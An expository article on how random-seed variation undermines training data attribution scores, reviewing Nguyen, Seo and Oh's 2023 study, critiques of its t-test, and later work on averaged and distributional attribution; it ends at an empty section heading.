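# How much training data attribution depends on the random seed: the 2023 study by Nguyen, Seo and Oh and the replies to it

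## What attribution scores measure and where the seed enters

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. A machine-learning model, such as a neural network that labels photographs, is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model makes only small errors on a collection of examples. An attribution method takes one training example and one test example (a train–test pair) and returns a score for how much the training example affected the model's behaviour on the test example. Engineers use these scores to find faulty data, and researchers use them to explain particular predictions.

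Training software also chooses the initial weights and the order of the data at random, and a number called the seed determines both. Runs that differ only in the seed produce different models and therefore different attribution scores. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) reported in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that this variation, or seed noise, is often larger than the effect being measured. How much that matters depends on which effect a score estimates and where the seed enters the estimate.

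### The leave-one-out effect

Train a model on all the data and record its loss on a test example, loss being a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Then delete one training example, train again, and record the loss on the same test example. The leave-one-out effect, written τ, is the difference:

τ = loss without the training example − loss with it

A positive τ means the training example helped with this test example, and a negative τ means it hurt. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trace the measure to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work in statistics in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Measuring τ for all n training examples takes n + 1 training runs, so most people who want attribution scores estimate it instead.

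The best-known estimate is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). In one demonstration, they took a hospital readmission dataset of 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 children who had not been readmitted. This left four children, three of whom had been readmitted. A model trained on the remaining data misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the scores of the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients.

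Finding wrong labels is the other common use. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, took handwritten 4s and 9s and relabelled a fifth of the 9s as 4s. A threshold on the average influence score flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.40% of the other images. In robotics, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 overview, credits Agia and colleagues with using influence functions to discard harmful robot demonstrations and getting state-of-the-art results from 33% of the original data. Data cleaning like Jørgensen and colleagues' pools scores over many test examples, so it can tolerate some errors in individual scores, but an explanation of a single prediction can't.

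### An influence function worked by hand

The simplest case is a model with one weight, c, which predicts c for every input. Let the training data be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the loss on a value x be ½(x − c)². Training minimises the average of the four losses. The slope of that average is c − 4, so the minimum is at c = 4, wherever the search begins. Without the 10, the minimum is at c = 2.

An influence function estimates that move without a second fit. Give the 10 a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε times the loss on 10. The slope is now (c − 4) + ε(c − 10), and it vanishes at

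c = (4 + 10ε) / (1 + ε)

Near ε = 0, this c rises at a rate of 6 per unit of ε. Each example has a weight of 1/4 in the average, so deleting the 10 means setting ε = −1/4. The straight-line estimate is then 4 − 6/4 = 2.5, while the true value is 2. They differ because the estimate follows the tangent at ε = 0 and the exact curve bends away from it. The gap shrinks with more data. For an average of n values, the estimated change is (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is three quarters here and 99.9% for a thousand values.

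Take a test value of 2. Its loss is 2 when c = 4 and 0 when c = 2, so τ = −2, which means that including the 10 raised the loss. The influence function multiplies the slope of the test loss at c = 4, which is 2, by the predicted move of −1.5 and gives −3. The sign is right, but the size is too large. A change of −3 would take the loss to −1, which is impossible for a squared error.

With many weights, slopes become gradients: lists of slopes, one for each weight. Write a for the gradient of the loss on the training example and b for the gradient of the loss on the test example, both at the trained weights. Then

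effect of up-weighting the example = −b · H⁻¹a

predicted effect of removing it = (1/n) b · H⁻¹a

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts a push on the weights into a change in them, which is large in directions where the loss curves little and small where it curves sharply. In the constant-fitting case, a = −6, b = 2 and H = 1, and the two formulas give 12 and −3.

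The derivation assumes a loss shaped like a bowl with a single bottom. A neural network's loss does not have that shape, and its Hessian may have directions of zero curvature, which leave it without an inverse, or negative curvature, which make the inverse meaningless. Researchers usually handle this with damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Damping can change the result substantially. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the inverse multiplies the gradient by 1,000, but with λ = 0.01 it multiplies the gradient by about 91.

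Koh and Liang tested the method on a small convolutional network of 2,616 weights, with λ = 0.01, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. However, they retrained from the weights the network had already reached instead of drawing new initial weights.

### Simpler scores, and a trap in the signs

Several methods drop the Hessian. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) measures how much one additional training step on an input would change the network's output on another input. Later work measures the change in loss instead, which is called the additional-step effect. For a small step, this effect is proportional to the product a · b, known as Grad-Dot. Grad-Cos divides that product by the lengths of both gradients, leaving only the angle between them. TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data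 Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), scores an example by the total fall in test loss over the training steps that used it. In practice, it adds up Grad-Dot scores, multiplied by the step size η, at a few saved checkpoints.

The table gives each score for the effect of the training value 10 on the test value 2, with η = 0.1 for scores that use a step size. One more step on the 10 moves c from 4 to 4.6.

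| Score | Formula | Value | A positive value means the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | loss without − loss with | −2 | helped |
| Influence function, removal form | (1/n) b · H⁻¹a | −3 | helped |
| Influence function, up-weighting form | −b · H⁻¹a | 12 | did harm |
| Grad-Dot | a · b | −12 | helped |
| Grad-Cos | a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) | −1 | helped |
| TracIn, final checkpoint only | η a · b | −1.2 | helped |
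| Additional-step effect | loss after the step − loss before | 1.38 | did harm |

The 10 is harmful in all seven rows, but in two of them the number is positive. This difference in sign matters for the 2023 study because Nguyen and colleagues define τ by removal but write the influence function in its up-weighting form. A perfect influence function of that form would have a correlation of −1 with the leave-one-out effect. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) also mix the two conventions in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They print the up-weighting formula and then describe it, divided by n, as the change after removal, which has the opposite sign.

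### Why the same data give different models

Every search for the constant c ends at 4, but a neural network's loss has many low points, and the starting weights help decide which one training reaches. The order of the data also matters, because training uses small groups of examples, called batches, and how much each batch changes the weights depends on where earlier batches left them. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network on handwritten digits under two data orders that differed only in the positions of two images from one class. An image received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

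Very small differences can change where training ends up. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues copied a network partway through training, slightly changed one copy, and then trained both on identical batches. Changing a single weight reliably sent the copies to different low points of the loss if it was done early in training, but not if it was done later. Networks already trained on other data were orders of magnitude more stable.

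For this reason, the effects of different sources of seed noise do not simply add together. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 paper on language models, reports the spread in final loss for a model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. If the two contributions were independent, the combined figure would have been about 0.0105. These figures are rough because each condition had only five runs, but they are consistent with the idea that any one disturbance is enough to cause most of the divergence.

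Training runs with the same seed may still produce different models. In *The FID Lottery*, a 2026 study of generative models, 24 retrainings shared their initial weights, data order and training noise, and differed only in the order in which several processors added rounded numbers. The distance between their final weight vectors was still about 5–6% of the vectors' length. However, the intended random draws caused most of the variation in the models' quality scores.

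*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes two ways training randomness affects an attribution experiment. The measured effect is noisy because retrained models vary. The estimate is also noisy because it is computed from the gradients of one trained model, which could have come out differently, and some methods add random approximations of their own. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise slowly. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of trainings needed to estimate one leave-one-out effect to within σ grows as 1/σ², so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The effect is usually tiny, because one example among n carries only 1/n of the weight in the average loss.

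### The first stability measurements

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how well attribution scores agree between training runs. Their main dataset had 1,000 training and 200 test images of the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and their model was a small convolutional network. They varied one factor at a time. For each test image, they scored all the training images under two runs and correlated the two lists of scores. They then averaged the correlations over the test images and over the six possible pairs of four seeds. The table gives the average Pearson correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

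| Score | Different initial weights | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.147 |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.011 |
| TracIn (checkpoints) | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.739 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.782 | 0.933 | 0.901 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.955 | 0.976 | 0.972 |

Karthikeyan and Søgaard's network was small enough for them to invert the exact Hessian, so a poor approximation of it does not explain why the influence functions failed. They did need damping, and small changes in it altered the scores a lot. The highest-scoring examples were not much more stable than the rest. Between initialisations, the top tenths of the lists overlapped by 19% for the leave-one-out effect and 26% for influence functions, compared with about 10% for unrelated lists. On a second dataset, of handwritten letters, both correlations between initialisations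 were below 0.01.

The leave-one-out correlation of 0.043 is the more troubling of the two figures because researchers check the other scores against leave-one-out effects. Karthikeyan and Søgaard kept the same initial weights when they retrained without an example, so each effect compares two runs with a common start rather than two unrelated networks. The low correlation could mean that an example's effect really differs from one initialisation to another. It could also mean that the deletion, like the disturbances in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, makes the second run diverge from the first, in which case much of the measured difference is due to chance.

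High correlations also need careful interpretation, because a score that ignored the model and compared pixels would agree perfectly between seeds. With only two digits in the data, a score can also reach a high correlation largely by separating images with the same label from images with the other one. This may be part of why Grad-Cos had a correlation of 0.955 between initialisations, although its top tenths overlapped by only 55%. Karthikeyan and Søgaard warn that the most stable methods, which they say include Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos, did worst in their practical test. They planted training images with a hidden trigger and a false label, then checked whether the scores, averaged over 20 models, identified them. The warning fits Grad-Dot better than Grad-Cos, because every method found the planted digits but only Grad-Cos and two versions of TracIn found the planted letters.

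## What Nguyen, Seo and Oh found, and how far it carries

Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that attribution scores were unstable and recommended averaging them over several models. In *A Bayesian Perspective On Training Data Attribution*, the first version of their paper, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) argued that an average is not enough, because it doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs. If a training example lowers a test loss by 0.50 in one run and raises it by 0.48 in the next, the mean effect is a reduction of 0.01, which is far from the effect in either run.

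Nguyen, Seo and Oh start from the fact that a dataset determines a distribution of possible models, called a posterior in Bayesian statistics, rather than a single model. Deleting an example changes that distribution. The leave-one-out effect τ is the loss of a model drawn from the distribution without the example, minus the loss of a model drawn from the distribution with it. τ is therefore a random variable with a mean and a variance.

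Nguyen and colleagues say that noise dominates when the standard deviation of τ exceeds its average magnitude, √Var(τ) > E|τ|. They recommend trusting attribution scores only for train–test pairs where the standard deviation is much smaller than the average magnitude. They conclude that attribution is unusable where no such pairs exist.

### The experiment

Measuring a distribution for every pair takes a lot of retraining, so the datasets were tiny. One had 150 training and 900 test images from three classes of MNIST (135,000 pairs). The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (250,000 pairs). The main model was a convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers and 225,034 weights. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned a vision transformer, a larger network already trained on other images. They used LoRA, which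 freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of added ones, in this case 597,514.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh trained with ten seeds and saved the model after each of the last five passes through the data. This gave 50 models trained on all the data and 50 more for each deleted example. On the small MNIST set, that takes 1,510 training runs, ten on all the data and ten for each of the 150 deletions. They deleted an image by setting its weight in the loss to zero. In some experiments the seeds changed the initial weights, and in others they changed only the order in which images entered the batches.

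They ran a t-test for every pair. The test divides the mean effect by its standard error, an estimate of the mean's uncertainty, and converts the result into a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a mean at least this far from zero if the true mean were zero. A pair with p below 0.05 is a low-noise pair. The table gives p-values averaged over all pairs for the two-layer CNN.

| Training images | What the seed changed | Leave-one-out effect | Influence function | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos | Additional-step effect |
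|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (MNIST) | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 | 0.254 |
| 150 (MNIST) | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.039 |
| 60,000 (MNIST) | Initial weights | 0.761 | 0.464 | 0.475 | 0.247 | 0.362 |
| 500 (CIFAR-10) | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 | 0.438 |
| 500 (CIFAR-10) | Batch order | 0.623 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.314 | 0.374 |

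The row for the full MNIST dataset covers only 1,000 pairs, from 100 training and 10 test images, because retraining on 60,000 images takes a lot of compute. For the last row, the paper also gives a leave-one-out figure of 0.487. One caption suggests that 0.623 comes from the final models alone, without the earlier checkpoints.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the initial weights cause more of the noise than the batch order. With the initial weights fixed, the mean p-value on the small MNIST set was 0.025, and nearly all pairs of training and test images counted as low-noise. They took this to mean that almost every training image had a consistent influence on every test image. Low-noise pairs appeared in all the CNN experiments, but the transformer had practically none. The paper shows the share of low-noise pairs in histograms and gives no single percentage.

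Grad-Cos was far more stable than the leave-one-out effect, and Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident. Whether that is fair depends on what the score is meant to estimate. An estimate of the effect in one particular run should vary as much as the runs do, but a perfect estimate of the mean effect would not vary between seeds at all, however noisy the effect itself was. Low variance is therefore a fault in an estimate of the mean only if the estimate is also wrong. The p-value can't show whether it is wrong, because it tests only whether a score differs reliably from zero.

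The CIFAR-10 figures come from an unusual network that classified about 99% of its training images correctly but only 37.7% of the test images, so most of the test predictions available to explain were wrong. The MNIST network reached 97% on test images. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets are much larger and that they tested only simple tasks and gradient-based scores.

The final version, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, also includes a practical test. Nguyen and colleagues gave some training images false labels, trained 50 models, and ranked the images by self-influence, the attribution score of an image for its own loss. An engineer looking for labeling mistakes would inspect the top of such a ranking. The share of false labels there varied widely from one model to another, so an engineer with a single model could find many or few of them by luck. This result does not depend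 on the t-test, and it shows that data cleaning is vulnerable to this variation when each image's rank depends on a single score.

### Influence functions did not match retraining

Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores for each pair over the 50 models and compared them with the pair's mean effect from leave-one-out retraining. They found no useful correlation for influence functions, Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos, and only a weak one among low-noise pairs. The difference in sign conventions does not explain this, since it would only reverse the sign of a correlation.

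The same scores agreed considerably with the additional-step effect. Nguyen and colleagues explain the contrast by the size of the change. An additional step moves the trained weights slightly, and the three scores use gradients at those same weights, so all of them describe a local change. Leave-one-out retraining removes the example from every step of training, and the weights can end up far from the original ones. This explanation extends an argument that Bae, Ng and colleagues made in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), which examined the gap between influence functions and retraining.

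Agreement with the additional-step effect is almost mathematically guaranteed, because for a small enough step that effect is proportional to Grad-Dot. The lack of correlation with retraining is more informative, but noise alone could explain much of it. If the measured means contained nine times as much variance from the seeds as from real differences between pairs, even an estimator that gave the exact mean effect for every pair could reach a correlation of at most √0.1, or about 0.32. The weak result on the pairs selected by the t-test would answer this objection if the test reliably selected pairs with little noise.

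Nguyen and colleagues also found that pairs with a large standard deviation in their leave-one-out effects tended to have a large one in their influence scores. The p-values matched poorly, however, so the two methods differed in which pairs they marked as low-noise. One possible reason is that some test images are hard, and both their losses and their gradients change a lot between models. Such images would produce matching standard deviations even if the two methods picked out different training images as important. An engineer therefore cannot find the low-noise pairs by computing influence functions for several seeds. Finding them takes retraining, which influence functions are meant to avoid.

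### Problems with the t-test

The t-test separates low-noise pairs from the rest, but as printed it has serious faults. The objections below come from analysing the paper's formulas and tables, not from rerunning the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues' released code may differ from the formulas.

With T models trained on all the data and T trained without the example, the printed method subtracts every loss in one group from every loss in the other. This gives T² differences. It then computes

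t = mean effect / √(variance of the T² differences / T²)

(The printed numerator subtracts the mean effect from the effect itself. That must be a slip, since a test against zero needs the mean effect there.)

With T = 50 there are 2,500 differences, and dividing by 2,500 is correct only if they are independent. They come from only 100 models, which are five checkpoints from each of 20 training runs using ten seeds. If the checkpoints within a run are nearly identical, and the runs with and without the example are unrelated, the right divisor is 10 and the printed standard error is too small by a factor of √250, or about 16.

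If the deleted example had no effect and the runs were unrelated, an error of that size would still make about nine in ten pairs pass the test as low-noise, with a mean p-value of about 0.04. The mean of 0.025 for MNIST with fixed initial weights is not much lower, so it is weak evidence that nearly every training image influences every test image.

The threshold also conflicts with the paper's definition of a trustworthy pair. With 2,500 in the divisor, p falls below 0.05 once the mean effect exceeds about 4% of the standard deviation, so a pair can count as low-noise even when its standard deviation is 25 times its mean effect.

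Another fault pushes the p-values the other way. The runs with and without an example share a seed, so a seed that gives a high loss on a test image in one run will often do so in the other. Comparing the two runs with the same seed cancels that shared part, but the printed formula mixes all the seeds together. Take three seeds and two imaginary training examples, A and B:

| Seed | Loss with all the data | Loss without A | Effect of A | Loss without B | Effect of B |
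|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

Both examples have a mean effect of 0.01. For A, the nine differences have a standard deviation of 0.37, so the standard error is 0.37/3, or 0.12, and t is 0.08. For B, the standard deviation is 0.36 and t is again about 0.08. Yet A helped by the same amount with every seed, while B helped twice and hurt once. A paired test, which uses only the three differences within seeds, does distinguish them. The effect of A doesn't vary, so t is infinite, while t for B is 0.17. For someone explaining one particular model, which is the aim of *MAGIC* (2025), each of the three values for B would be correct for its own model.

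The high p-values suggest that this fault mattered. When there is no effect, a calibrated test gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, and real effects lower the mean. Means of 0.692 and 0.761 are therefore too high for a calibrated test. The printed formula gives such values when each run stays close to its partner with the same seed, because the mean effect is then tiny compared with the differences between seeds.

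Assuming normally distributed errors and no true effects, a mean p-value of 0.692 requires the losses of partner runs to have a correlation above 0.99 across seeds. That is possible in such short runs, which took about 480 steps on CIFAR-10 and 75 on the small MNIST set. If the correlation was lower, the code probably computes something other than the printed formula. If it really was that high, a paired test could have found consistent effects that the printed test missed.

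The large number of pairs also makes the averages look more precise than they are. Vary and colleagues point out that all test examples share the noise of a single training run. In the 2023 study, the same ten runs on the full data are used to compute all 135,000 MNIST effects, so chance variation in those runs shifts many effects together. Even a perfectly calibrated test would pass 5% of pairs by chance, which is 6,750 on the small MNIST set and 12,500 on CIFAR-10. Low-noise pairs are therefore evidence of real effects only if their share is clearly above 5%.

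### Dataset size and model complexity

Nguyen and colleagues report that scores tend to be noisier with larger datasets. They suggest that a larger dataset can form more different batches, which adds variation. But their p-values do not rise steadily. The table gives their mean for the leave-one-out effect when the initial weights varied.

| MNIST training images | Mean p-value | CIFAR-10 training images | Mean p-value |
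|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.058 | 100 | 0.665 |
| 60 | 0.421 | 200 | 0.552 |
| 90 | 0.714 | 300 | 0.543 |
| 120 | 0.675 | 400 | 0.619 |
| 150 | 0.331 | 500 | 0.692 |
| 180 | 0.374 | 600 | 0.665 |

On MNIST the mean more than halves between 90 and 150 images, and on CIFAR-10 it falls and then rises. Nguyen, Seo and Oh write in their appendix that dataset size has no connection with the distribution of p-values. These experiments do not establish a trend with dataset size, although a single example does matter less in a large dataset.

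To support its claim that more complex models give noisier scores, the paper compares two networks tested under different sources of randomness. The two-layer CNN has p-values of 0.025 on MNIST and 0.623 on CIFAR-10, while a CNN with three convolutional layers has 0.370 and 0.687. But the two-layer figures come from experiments that varied the batch order, and according to the full list of results, the three-layer figures come from experiments that varied the initial weights. When the initial weights vary for both, the extra layer makes almost no difference. The two-layer network then has p-values of 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.370 and 0.687 for the three-layer network.

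Under varied batch order, the transformer had mean p-values of 0.786 on MNIST and 0.777 on CIFAR-10. These are higher than the two-layer CNN's, but complexity is only one of the differences between the models. The transformer had also been pretrained on other images, and most of its weights stayed frozen. Kwok and colleagues found networks of that kind much less sensitive to small disturbances. If deleting one image hardly changed the tuned transformer, the test as printed would give high p-values even for small effects that were perfectly consistent.

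### What the evidence supports

The finding of large variation between seeds holds despite these objections. The mislabelling test shows it without p-values, and Karthikeyan and Søgaard found low correlations between seeds by a different method. The high p-values can also be read as effect sizes instead of test results. Under the printed formula, p = 0.692 corresponds to a mean effect of about 0.8% of the standard deviation between unmatched runs. A researcher who trained one model with an example and another without it, using different seeds, would learn almost nothing about that example from the difference in loss.

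The test as printed can pass pairs with no effect and reject pairs with a perfectly steady one, so the study's histograms do not reliably show how rare consistent effects are. Among the low-noise pairs, the weak correlation between influence functions and retraining is also in doubt, because the study used this test to select those pairs.

A better test would average the five checkpoints in each run and compare runs only within seeds. With ten seeds, this leaves ten differences for each pair, and p falls below 0.05 when their mean exceeds about 0.72 of their standard deviation. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on large-scale attribution, reports an experiment with matched runs of this kind, using the language model GPT-2 small, 1,024 training sequences and 50 seeds. For each seed, one run used all the data and 50 runs each omitted one sequence, and all 51 shared their initial weights and batches.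 Measuring the effects of 50 sequences this way took 2,550 training runs.

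## Averaging over training runs, or predicting their whole distribution

Measuring effects over many seeds makes sense if the goal is to understand a training procedure rather than one model it produced. An engineer deciding whether to delete a training example usually cares about the procedure, because the next model will come from a new run with a new seed. Researchers who take this view began by averaging attribution scores over runs, and some now try to predict the whole distribution of outcomes.

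### Expected scores

Karthikeyan and Søgaard proposed expected influence scores, which average the influence score of each train–test pair over many models trained with different initial weights and data orders. To test whether these averages are stable, they trained two separate sets of 20 models and correlated the averages from one set with those from the other. The table compares these correlations with those between single models.

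| Score | Digits, single models | Digits, averages of 20 | Letters, single models | Letters, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Influence function | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.011 |
| TracIn (checkpoints) | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.710 | 0.944 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.759 | 0.960 | 0.532 | 0.865 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

Averaging made the already stable scores more stable, but not influence functions. If every score were the sum of a shared part and well-behaved independent noise, a correlation of r between single models would become 20r/(1 + 19r) between averages over 20 models. The formula gives 0.86 for the leave-one-out effect on digits and 0.14 for influence functions, well above the measured correlations of 0.595 and 0.005.

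Occasional extreme scores could explain the shortfall. Influence functions are prone to them because they use the inverse Hessian, and one model with such scores can dominate an average of 20. Even without extreme scores, raising a correlation of 0.008 to 0.9 would require averages of more than 1,100 models each.

### The linear datamodeling score

A stable average can still be wrong, so researchers compare scores with the results of retraining. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

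1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on one test example.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The sum serves as the predicted output.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by average actual output, and correlate the two rankings.
5. Repeat for other test examples and average the correlations.

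The second step uses several seeds because an attribution method can't predict how the random seed will affect a new run. With one run per subset, even a perfect method would get a mediocre LDS.

Vary and colleagues work out how mediocre. Write g for the predicted output of a subset, F for the mean output of all the models that training on it could produce, and ε for one run's deviation from F. The average over R runs, f, equals F plus the average of R independent deviations. Across subsets,

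Cov(g, f) = Cov(g, F)

Var(f) = σ_F² + σ_ε²/R

Here σ_F² is the variance caused by changing the data and σ_ε² the variance caused by the seed. The covariance is unaffected because the deviations average to zero and are independent of g. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so noise makes the denominator larger and leaves the numerator alone. With λ = σ_ε²/σ_F², the noise-to-signal ratio,

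observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three tasks. They trained 12,000 copies of ResNet-9, a small image network, on subsets of CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned 8,000 copies of BERT on QNLI, where it judges whether a sentence answers a question, and 8,000 copies of GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). The percentages in the table, calculated from the formula, show how much of the true correlation remains.

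| Task | Median λ | 1 seed per subset | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 47.5% | 77% | 92% |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

The formula applies to the ordinary Pearson correlation, but in these experiments the rank correlation differed from it by only about 0.02 at most.

The language models' lower ratios may be due to pretraining, as the results of Kwok and colleagues suggest, since the image networks started from random weights. But the tasks differ in other ways too. The GPT-2 ratio also leaves out part of the noise, because Vary and colleagues reused each seed for every subset and subtracted the seed's average effect, which does not change the correlation.

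Their correction estimates the noise variance and subtracts it instead of averaging the noise away. On CIFAR-10 with two seeds per subset, in units where σ_F² is 1, the two-run averages have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, so the observed correlation is only 61% of the true one. The disagreement between the two runs on each subset gives an estimate of σ_ε², which is 3.43. Subtracting half of that from 2.715 leaves the signal variance of 1, and using this in the correlation's denominator recovers the true correlation.

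With this correction, Vary and colleagues reproduced the conventional five-seed LDS at the same accuracy with between a half and a fifth as many retrainings. The advantage grows with the budget when estimating the noise-free LDS. By their error bounds, halving the error takes four times as many runs with the correction and eight times as many with plain averaging, which needs both more subsets and more seeds. A separate correction removes a bias from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this second correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

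### Noise in the scores themselves

These corrections make the evaluation more accurate but don't change the attribution scores, which also have seed noise. The same algebra applies to that noise. If scores are averaged over an ensemble of E models, the measured correlation is the true correlation divided by √(1 + c/E), where c is the noise-to-signal ratio of a single model's scores. If c were 1, the measured correlation would be 71% of the true one with one model and 95% with ten.

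An engineer can therefore estimate c from a small ensemble and decide whether a larger one is worth the compute. In most of their tests, Vary and colleagues predicted the LDS of larger ensembles to within 0.008 using only two members.

For influence functions, they used EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is easier to invert. Averaged over ten GPT-2 models, it reached an LDS of 0.464 with five retraining seeds. Removing the remaining retraining noise would raise that only to about 0.48, so most of the gap to a perfect score has other causes. Averaged influence functions still did much better here than in the leave-one-out comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. The two studies used different models and approximations, and they also removed very different amounts of data.

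### Removing one example or half the data

Each subset in Vary and colleagues' experiments contained half the training data, or 25,000 of 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. Their ratios therefore describe the effect of changing thousands of examples at once, and the ratios for single examples are far worse.

Suppose the effects of the n training examples are additive, and let v be the variance of those effects across examples. If each run trains on a random half of the data, the variance in the output due to the data is about nv/4. If each run instead leaves out a single example, that variance is only v. The seed noise in each run stays about the same, so λ is n/4 times as large.

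For CIFAR-10, this raises λ from 3.43 to about 43,000. With one seed, the measured correlation would then be about 0.5% of the true one, and reaching 77% would take 62,500 seeds per deleted image instead of five. GPT-2 had only 4,656 training passages, so its λ rises to about 450, and one seed would give roughly 5%.

These figures are rough, because the effects of individual examples aren't always additive. Karthikeyan and Søgaard give the example of two neighbouring points that each hold a classifier's boundary in place, so that deleting either one changes almost nothing but deleting both moves the boundary. Matching seeds can also cancel much of the noise, particularly in fine-tuning. Some examples have unusually large effects, although on these figures a CIFAR-10 image would need about 200 times the typical effect to equal the noise of one run.

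The effect of deleting a chosen group of examples is easier to distinguish from seed noise than the effect of deleting one. If 100 examples all push a test loss in the same direction, removing them has about 100 times the effect of removing one, while the seed noise is unchanged. Influence functions can therefore help choose a group to delete even when retraining can't confirm the score of any one member.

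### When the mean is not enough

All these methods aim at a mean. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the target should be the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. Let X be a measurement, such as a test loss, in a run that includes the example, and Y the same measurement in a run without it. They define three kinds of influence:

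- Mean influence is E(X) − E(Y). For a loss, its sign is the opposite of τ's.
- Variance influence is Var(Y) − Var(X), the increase in variance when the example goes.
- Wasserstein influence is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

A training example could keep a test loss at 0.5 in every run, when without it the loss would be 0.1 in half the runs and 0.9 in the other half. Its mean influence is zero, but its variance influence is 0.16 and its Wasserstein influence is 0.4. An engineer who looked only at the mean would delete the example and make training unreliable.

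Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the idea on a small regression network, using a public dataset about concrete. They predicted the distribution of outputs after removing part of the data, then retrained without that part to obtain the actual distribution. The predicted distribution was closer to the actual one than the original models' distribution was, in both mean and Wasserstein distance.

They made the predictions with unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through every training step. Alongside the weights, it tracks r, the rate at which the weights would change if the example counted for less in the loss. For training on all the data at once, with a the example's gradient, H the Hessian and η the step size,

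new r = (1 − ηH) r + ηa

The first term shrinks earlier changes, because curvature pulls the weights back towards the minimum. The second adds the effect of the current step. In the earlier example of fitting a constant to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the values for the 10 at the minimum are a = −6 and H = 1. With η = 0.1, r goes from 0 to −0.6, then −1.14, and eventually settles at −6. Dividing by four, the number of examples, gives −1.5, which is the change the influence function predicts.

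That loss has a single low point, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for losses with many. As training continues, r approaches the influence function at whichever low point the run reaches, plus a possible movement in flat directions that depends on the run's history. The proof does not need a bowl-shaped loss, but it does assume the following:

- The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and change smoothly, and the weights and r stay bounded.
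- The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The run ends at a local minimum, not a saddle point.
- At the minima, every non-zero curvature stays above some fixed positive value, and the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions.
- Steepest descent from nearby points settles at a minimum fast enough.

To use influence functions this way, an engineer trains several models, shifts each by its own influence estimate, and treats the shifted models as a sample of what retraining would produce. The sample could be accurate as a whole even if actually retraining each model would have ended at a different low point of the loss. On a conference poster, Mlodozeniec and Reid report that this use of influence functions was better at choosing which data to prune for vision transformers than a version with all randomness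 fixed. They also blame the poor leave-one-out results of earlier work on too few runs, which fits the large values of λ for single examples.

The theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions for deletion, because it concerns a tiny reduction in an example's weight, while deletion removes all of it. Shifting each model near its own low point also leaves the share of runs at each low point unchanged. If deleting an example sent 60% of runs to one low point instead of 50%, the shifted sample would still have 50% there.

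### How easily can the runs be told apart?

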